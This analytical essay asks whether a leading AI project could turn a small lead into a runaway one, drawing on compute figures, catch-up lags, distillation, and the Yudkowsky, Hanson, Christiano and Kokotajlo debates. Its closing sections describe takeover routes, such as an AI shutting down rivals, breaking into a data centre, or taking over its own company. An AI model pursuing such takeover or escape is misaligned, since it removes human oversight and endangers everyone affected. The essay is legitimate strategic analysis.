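Spending figures cover even fewer organisations. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's was $4.1 billion in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. On these figures, OpenAI spent about twice as much as Anthropic in 2025 but had only about 1.5 times as much computing power by year-end, possibly because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Similar figures are missing for Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, so we can't reliably calculate OpenAI's or Anthropic's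 share of world spending.

A developer could also raise its research share suddenly by serving fewer customers. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If it moved all of that computing to research, its research computing would grow by at most half. If OpenAI did the same, its research computing would double, based on how it divided its computing in 2025. Either company would give up revenue, and Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve.

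### Headcount, quality and AI labour

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus. That includes people who do no research, and there is no good worldwide count of researchers to compare it with. Anthropic's entire staff would be 5% of the total if 100,000 people do research that it can use, and 27% if only 20,000 do. The share depends almost entirely on whether the total includes academics, chip designers and programmers of open-source software.

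A headcount also gives every researcher equal weight. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, which makes sense only if its managers believed that a few people could contribute far more than the average researcher. A company with 5% of the researchers might therefore do much more than 5% of the useful work.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers some evidence on how much a company's own methods matter. It separates the effects of training computing, release date and developer on the performance of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the most capable models, training computing explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Some developers got better performance from the same amount of training computing, but this advantage mattered more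 among weaker models.

Talent may still matter. If one laboratory has an idea and everyone adopts it within months, it counts in the statistics as progress over time, which all developers share. A laboratory could therefore produce most of the field's ideas and show almost no advantage. The study is better evidence that ideas spread than of which laboratories produce them.

As AI takes over research, a project's share will depend less on its staff and more on its chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. A company with 15% of that capacity could run 5 million to 26 million agents if it used its chips for nothing else. At that scale, a few thousand human researchers would matter mainly for their judgement. Anthropic appears to be planning for this, since thezvi describes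 "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan.

That company's share of AI labour would still depend on the quality of its models. If it kept a private model that did twice as much useful research per chip as anyone else's, its 15% of the chips would supply 26% of the AI labour.

A defensible estimate of the largest project's share of relevant research at the end of 2025, measured by computing, is 10% to 30%. With a share in that range, the project would need an internal speed-up of about two to nine times to reach the crossover in the simple calculation. The data do not support a narrower range, or any comparable range based on staff or the quality of ideas. The share would be lower if it were possible to count research that uses little AI computing, such as mathematics and much of chip design.

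### How long followers take to catch up

The most systematic measurements compare the best models overall with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI calculated the lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date when the best model overall was not clearly better.

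"Clearly better" is a demanding standard for the leader. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as level with the leader if it won in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher central score, the lag is six months.

Open-weight models were also eight points behind on average. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling software efficiency adds seven points. By that estimate, a leader would gain eight points by making its software about 3.5 times as efficient.

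Even the stricter figure may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Leading laboratories also don't always release their best models.

In cybersecurity, the lag is similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its first analysis of the subject, published in 2026, that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, has described its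 V4 model as three to six months behind the frontier overall, according to Lawfare.

Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months. They measure how long followers take to match a result, which can differ from how long an idea takes to spread. DeepSeek released V4 late because it first tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. A follower may therefore understand a discovery months before it has the hardware to use it. It may also match an old score with its own methods, without learning anything from the leader.

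### The tie in November 2026

The leading closed developers are much closer to each other. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Epoch index with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By mid-September, OpenAI led again, with 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI. These margins are too small to establish a clear lead, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone ran from 156 to 167 in Epoch AI's May data.

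Anthropic then opened a larger gap with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for the model, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's revised score of 169. At the earlier trend, five points would be about four months of progress. Anthropic's public lead lasted about a week, until Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

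OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in that time, because training and testing a leading model takes much longer. The two companies must have been making similar progress in parallel, perhaps using many of the same earlier ideas. The tie is therefore weak evidence of how fast a new discovery spreads, but it shows that a visible lead of several months can vanish when a rival releases a model it has been working on all along.

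It also doesn't show that the companies were level internally. Suppose one company releases a model a month after finishing it and another waits six months. If they release equally capable models on the same day, the second company reached that level five months earlier and may already have something better. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and saw one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. Anthropic gave that model only to selected organisations. The public got some of its capabilities with Claude Fable, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Fable 5 did not top the public index until June, so for about two months public rankings did not reflect an advance that Anthropic had already made.

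### What followers save

Catching up seems to take much less computing than leading. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150, but GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train. The computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and six months of progress in algorithms would explain part of the difference.

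Research costs differ too. OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch AI thinks one reason is probably that a company at the frontier has many plausible research directions and must run expensive experiments to find out which ones work. Followers can skip many dead ends. Even if a leader explains nothing, releasing a model shows rivals that a better result is possible.

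SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an important advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. It counts three such eras in language models, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. If it is right, an average lag of four months combines longer gaps early in each era with shorter ones later. A self-improving project would presumably be at the start of a new era, so the average could understate its lead.

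### Distillation

Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies hid behind networks of resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly reduces their development time and costs, but they don't estimate by how much.

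The advisory has errors that call for some caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case the dates they give are wrong.

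The evidence for distillation itself is better. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and American companies use it too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, had trained models on OpenAI's output.

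Distillation can teach a student model to solve the problems its teacher solves, but it doesn't show the student's developer how the teacher was trained. It can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the gains may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). But if the distilled abilities include research and coding, the follower's own research speeds up.

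### Staff moves and theft

People who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and five years later the two companies were alternating in first place. Quick results also followed Meta's recruiting. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model scored 155 on the Epoch index, less than three points below the best model at the time. Meta had also greatly increased its spending on computing, so the result can't be credited to the hires alone. Less knowledge may spread through job changes if AI does most of the research, because a laboratory could then need fewer people who know its methods.

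Theft could spread a discovery faster than any other channel. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model within days if it had enough chips, even if the owner had never released it. Publicly known cases have been less serious. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Nobody knows how many thefts go undetected, so nobody can estimate how much theft shortens the average lag.

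### Publication and secrecy

Nobody has measured the share of recent algorithmic progress that laboratories have published. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an account of Mertens and colleagues' study, distinguishes progress shared across the field from advantages specific to one company. This distinction does not exactly match the one between published and secret research. Shared progress includes methods that spread when staff change employers, and methods that several laboratories discovered separately and never published. Some company advantages come from careful engineering that rivals could read about and still fail to copy.

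Outsiders now seem to know less about the leading models. Epoch AI's database includes estimates of the computing used to train Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. This is only one basic fact about each model, but a company that hides how much computing it used is unlikely to publish its best training methods.

Even so, the lag behind closed models has grown only from about three months to four since 2025. Secrecy about methods has therefore not stopped others from catching up, at least while laboratories keep releasing their models. If a laboratory kept its best model entirely internal, rivals would also be unable to distill it or learn from its release that such a result was possible. They would have to rely on former employees, theft and their own research.

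## Can a small lead turn into a runaway one?

The measured gaps between AI developers are a few months long, and how much they matter depends on how much progress happens in that time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief common among people who expect one country or company to dominate. On this view, once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, faster and faster, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

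The gap between a leader and a rival can be measured as a time lead or as a capability ratio, and one can grow while the other shrinks. The time lead is the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is than the rival at a given moment.

### The same three months at different speeds

Suppose two projects follow the same capability curve, one three months behind the other, and neither learns from the other. The time lead stays at three months. The ratio of their capabilities is the factor by which the leader's capability grew over the past three months, so it changes when the growth rate changes. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast, and capability in them means software efficiency.

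If efficiency doubles every six months, the leader stays 1.4 times ahead. Below the threshold, the ratio shrinks. With r at 0.8, λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, it falls from about 1.5 at the start to 1.2 after three years and 1.08 after ten.

Above the threshold it rises. With r at 1.25 and λ at 1, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, and the ratio depends on how close the leader is to that date:

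capability ratio = (1 + time lead ÷ leader's time left)^5

The power of 5 is 1/(λ − β), with β at 0.8.

| Leader's time left | Leader's next doubling takes | Capability ratio with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.1 months | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 1.6 months | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 24 days | 7.6 |
| 3 months | 12 days | 32 |
| 1 month | 4 days | about 1,000 |

Ord also argues, in general terms, that self-improvement widens the capability gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

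In the lower rows of the table, software doubles in days, which a minimum cycle time might prevent. Suppose the doubling time shrinks to two weeks and then stays there. The leader is about 21 times ahead when it reaches this speed. The ratio keeps rising until the follower reaches the same speed three months later, and then settles near 90, because six and a half doublings fit into three months. If no doubling could take less than three months, the ratio would never exceed 2.

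If capability had a ceiling, the follower would reach it three months after the leader, and the ratio would return to 1. The leader would keep only what it had gained while it was ahead.

### How much computing makes up for a late start

Real projects have different amounts of computing, and in this model that difference can easily outweigh a head start. With λ at 1, a project with twice the research computing improves twice as fast at every level of efficiency. When the leader has 24 months left, a rival three months behind with the same computing has 27. If the rival instead has 12.5% more research computing than the leader, both reach the end of the curve on the same day, and the capability ratio stays at 1.8. With more than that, the rival overtakes the leader.

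The longer a rival waits, the more computing it needs to catch up. It needs 50% more when the leader has six months left, and four times as much when the leader has one month left. A rival that waits for clear evidence of a runaway lead may therefore need far more chips than it can buy. Extra computing also helps less if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.25, the rival with 27 months left would need 27% more computing instead of 12.5%.

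The same arithmetic can create a lead between projects that start level. If two projects are each 27 months from finishing and one then gets 12.5% more research computing, it finishes three months before the other. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such similar amounts of computing that outsiders could not have told which was in the better position, even if they had known this model was right.

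### Countries, species and AI projects

So far the two projects have learned nothing from each other. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge compounds, the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead of the next. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. The ancestors of humans, however, did pull away from chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements could pass into the chimpanzee gene pool.

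AI projects could resemble either case. Yudkowsky listed the conditions for two extremes.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | So different that an AI can more easily relearn a lesson from data than copy it from another AI | Similar enough for AIs to trade knowledge and code |
| Discoveries | Leading projects keep most of them secret | Selling a discovery earns more than using it alone, so few stay secret |
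| Number of projects | Few leaders | Very many |
| What passes the threshold | One AI, through a basic improvement no one else has | The whole economy of AIs, no part of which could do it alone |
| Very large AIs | Stay unified as they add hardware | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Followers | The leader can shut them down or restrict them | They catch up cheaply, and leaders neither eliminate nor absorb them |
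| Size of leads | A late jump in ability turns seven days into a technological gulf | Nobody solves 90% of a hard problem before someone else has solved 88% |

The seven-day lead is the hardest item in the local column to meet. If software doubles every two weeks, a seven-day lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.4. A factor of 1,000 would require ten doublings in those seven days, or one every 17 hours. In an estimate of theoretical limits, Forethought considers it conceivable that the combined effect of better software and more computing could double about once a day. At that speed, a seven-day lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 128.

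Besides speed, Yudkowsky's scenario relies on some discoveries opening up new kinds of technology all at once. His example was predicting protein structure well enough to design molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction in 2020, but this gave the company no power of the kind Yudkowsky described. That counts only partly against his example, because the power was supposed to come from the molecular machines.

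He also described a case too extreme for him to believe. If a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence five seconds later, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. The discoverer would have no reason to sell it either, since keeping it secret for five seconds would be worth more than anything a buyer could pay. With returns that high, there would be one winner almost regardless of everything else in the table. People who disagree about whether takeoff would be local or global therefore disagree partly about r and cycle time.

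A global takeoff might not include people, because they cannot install new algorithms in their brains. Yudkowsky compared them to a country that keeps out foreign investment by law and can stay poor while its neighbours trade and grow.

### Hanson on sharing

Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike. He argued that new technologies start out in a "dizzying variety of styles" and converge as people learn what works. Projects could then trade and share improvements easily, so no single project would get far ahead and the whole economy would accelerate together. Yudkowsky replied that sharing would be hard even between AIs of the same design. If two such AIs saw an apple for the first time, they would form separate concepts of it, and their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages.

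*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores both men's predictions, judges Hanson clearly right about this. AI developers have largely settled on one design, the transformer. They can use what one model has learned about images or text as the starting point for another. They can even average the weights of two models with the same design and training data to get a working mixture of both.

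In 2013 Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson's argument, together with the gains chess programs had made from shared code, had made a global takeoff seem "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the balance might be close enough for policy to decide the outcome. In that case, a careful project with enough money, computing power and talent could stay ahead even if leads would normally be small.

AI companies have converged on similar designs, so sharing improvements would be technically easy, but they may choose not to. The leading companies now publish little about how they train their best models. Similar designs also make secrecy more valuable, because a rival could use a leaked improvement immediately.

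The retrospective also favours Hanson on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Since 2012, however, most large advances have relied on much more computing power. An unknown team in a basement is therefore less likely to gain a runaway lead, and the rivals with the most chips are best placed to respond.

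### Slightly worse AI

A lead can also stay small because nobody makes a large jump. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the later one, which would therefore face opponents with better technology than today's.

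Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

The research group AI Impacts reaches a similar view from the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare, with about five verified cases. The owner of any new software can copy it onto a huge number of computers at once, and each copy usually replaces a program that was only slightly worse. That makes copying a weak reason to expect AI to be an exception, though many people cite it.

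Human evolution is harder to dismiss, since a small biological change separated humans from other apes and made them far more capable. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. If it had been, it might have produced apes with smaller brains that were only somewhat worse than people at both. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the intermediate steps. The group found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but called the question open.

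The three-month illustration shows a limit to this reasoning. Its growth has no jumps, and at every moment the leader's AI from a few days earlier is only slightly worse than its current one, yet the capability ratio reaches 1,000. Christiano's argument makes it unlikely that a powerful AI will arrive in an otherwise unchanged world. But unless rivals also remain close in capability, and not just in months, it doesn't show that leads stay small. AI Impacts concedes that a fast enough feedback loop would look much like a jump.

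### Kokotajlo's case for a runaway leader

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced this term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination".

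Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when steamships with iron hulls arrived, and Germany in 1939 would probably have defeated the combined armies of 1910. No country ever had a 30-year lead, but if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage, and technology projects often have leads of that length.

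Kokotajlo then argued that a project could keep its lead. The leading AI companies would stop publishing while still reading what everyone else published. They could run at a loss for years on money from investors or, as DeepMind was doing, from a parent company. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because they would still depend on people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Keeping secrets is also much easier for one company than for a whole economy like Britain's, which failed to keep its industrial technology at home despite laws against exporting it.

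In Kokotajlo's example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months halfway through the takeoff, which he equates to 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equals only 5 to 50 years at the old pace. For six months to match a 30-year lead, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

### The mistake about time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step because it confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

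Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that speed up on the way onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The cars represent projects that each rely entirely on their own discoveries. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and everyone has access to the other 90%, the situation is more like a strong wind supplying most of the acceleration and pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks sharply.

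A rough calculation shows how much a lead can shrink as research speeds up. It assumes that each project's own discoveries are proportional to the ideas it already has, and that public research speeds up as fast as the leader does. By the time progress is ten times as fast, the leader's stock of extra ideas has grown by about 26%. But because new ideas now arrive ten times faster, a three-month lead has fallen to less than two weeks, and the leader's percentage advantage has shrunk about eightfold.

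A lead therefore need not grow when progress accelerates. The ratio of the leader's capability to its rivals' rises if the acceleration comes from the leader's private work, but falls towards 1 if it comes mostly from shared research. Hanson's argument that no project does more than a small share of the relevant research is thus also a reason to expect leads to shrink. Kokotajlo sees "a strong automatic force" against a decisive advantage when many projects contribute to a takeoff.

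Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a runaway lead. He did not support this judgement with a calculation, and 30% is close to the upper end of the share that the largest company may already do. With r at 1.25, a company starting at 30% would still have to become about nine times as productive, while everyone else's productivity stayed the same, before its private loop could sustain acceleration.

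One reader of the review asked whether military dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that a model built that way could be better. It would give the original argument more support, because the lead in ideas grows, though by only a quarter in the calculation above.

### Copying

Besides using shared research, followers can keep up by copying what the leader has tried to keep secret, usually for much less than it cost to discover. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some statistical evidence of catching up. It compares how far 12 developers were behind their best rival in various categories of task with how much their next models improved. A 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

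The pattern mostly reflects developers improving in the categories where they were weakest, and depends less on how strong their models were overall. They could be imitating other developers or working on their own obvious weaknesses. Random error would also produce some of this pattern, because a model that scores unusually badly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores better.

Followers would have to copy the leader faster and faster to stop acceleration from magnifying its lead. In the illustration with r at 1.25, a three-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 when the leader has 24 months left. To keep the ratio at 1.8 when the leader has one month left, followers would have to cut the lag to under four days. They could steal a model's weights that quickly, but they could not train a new model with the leader's method in that time unless training had become much faster.

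According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the strongest objection to a runaway lead is that the leader might not be able to prevent copying. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of performance rising with the computing used to answer, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers can distill the models they pay to use, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to copy it. The American government could ban the sale of these products, but the companies would lose revenue and might lose business to Chinese competitors.

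Selling AI services abroad would also spread the technology that AI helps to create. Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. If an American AI told workers in a German factory how to build better robots, those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation of robots that they helped to build.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become easier to keep instead. Once AI systems replace the human researchers, no person needs to know the secrets, so nobody can sell them or take them to a new job. A more advanced AI should also be better at defending its owner's computers. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it started an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before the others, and nobody attacked it or cut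 off its trade.

This would close the channels that have mattered most so far, and it extends Kokotajlo's 2019 point that spying doesn't get faster as research does. But it assumes that the leader can trust its own AI systems and that its defences improve before a rival steals the model. A rival that stole the model even once would have a copy of the AI systems that do the research, not just one of their ideas.

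### From companies to countries

A country has more ways to keep a lead than a company does. Forethought's argument begins with economic growth. If two economies grow exponentially at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. But if each economy's growth rate keeps rising with its own size, the larger one grows faster and ends up with almost all of the world's output.

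Because other countries can trade with each other, a country or group of countries would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A single country might still reach the required share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

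Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought suggests output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, a government might accept a temporary loss in exchange for permanent dominance. Members of a winning group would also have to worry that 51% of them might later do the same to the other 49%.

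Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to do this, though still "strikingly plausible". Similarly, according to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not expect a corporation to do so.

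### Who would hold the power

The feedback loop that drives the acceleration also affects how concentrated power becomes. Forethought compares three kinds of intelligence explosion and very roughly estimates the chance that progress would accelerate in each, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

| What AI improves | Chance of acceleration | Who controls the process | Countries likely to be involved |
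|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | The United States |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% | All of these, plus owners of mines, power stations and other industry | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |

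The software loop carries the greatest risk of concentrating power. The leader already has everything the loop needs, so a big enough explosion could leave one country, or even one company, far ahead. It is also the fastest loop, so followers have the least time to catch up.

The slower loops spread power because the leader needs other companies' factories. A company with much better software would still have to buy lithography machines from the Netherlands and have chips made in Taiwan, and either government could set conditions. Delays of months or years would also give followers time to catch up in software. China might gain most from the full industrial loop, since it can build quickly and has a large industrial base.

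These outcomes could follow one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows. Chips and factories then take years to drive the next acceleration. The first company to finish the software stage would have a very large lead for a short time. To keep that lead, it would have to use it to gain chips, factories or political control before its rivals caught up.

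### What a lead can be used for

In the illustration, a capability ratio of 1,000 means that the leader gets 1,000 times as much research from each chip. This does not by itself give the leader the power to stop a rival, because turning research into weapons, cyberattacks, persuasive messages or wealth takes time, and most of these also need things that software can't supply.

Writers who think a decisive advantage is a real possibility imagine different ways of gaining one. In Yudkowsky's local takeoff, the leading AI shuts its competitors down or restricts their growth by technical means. In Forethought's scenario, one country becomes so much richer than the others that it never has to attack them. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism strengthened by AI, rather than by force, probably after the company's own AI has taken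 over the company.

A three-month lead suits some of these routes better than others. An AI might break into a rival's data centre within days. Winning over a government would probably take longer than three months, and outgrowing the world economy would take years, so for either route the lead would have to last longer or the leader would have to slow its rivals down first.

The military comparison is also weaker than it was for the fleets of 1850, because a nuclear missile that is 30 years out of date can still destroy a city, while a warship that old may be useless in battle. To ignore the threat of retaliation, a leader would have to be able to stop nearly all of a rival's missiles and be confident that it could.

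Kokotajlo notes that a project with such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to take over the world, and might instead use its position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. An AI with its own goals might be less restrained.

Governments can act before rival laboratories can catch up. In the illustration, when the leader has two years left, it is less than twice as capable as its nearest rival and still runs on chips in buildings that officials can enter. A government could also act through the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic.
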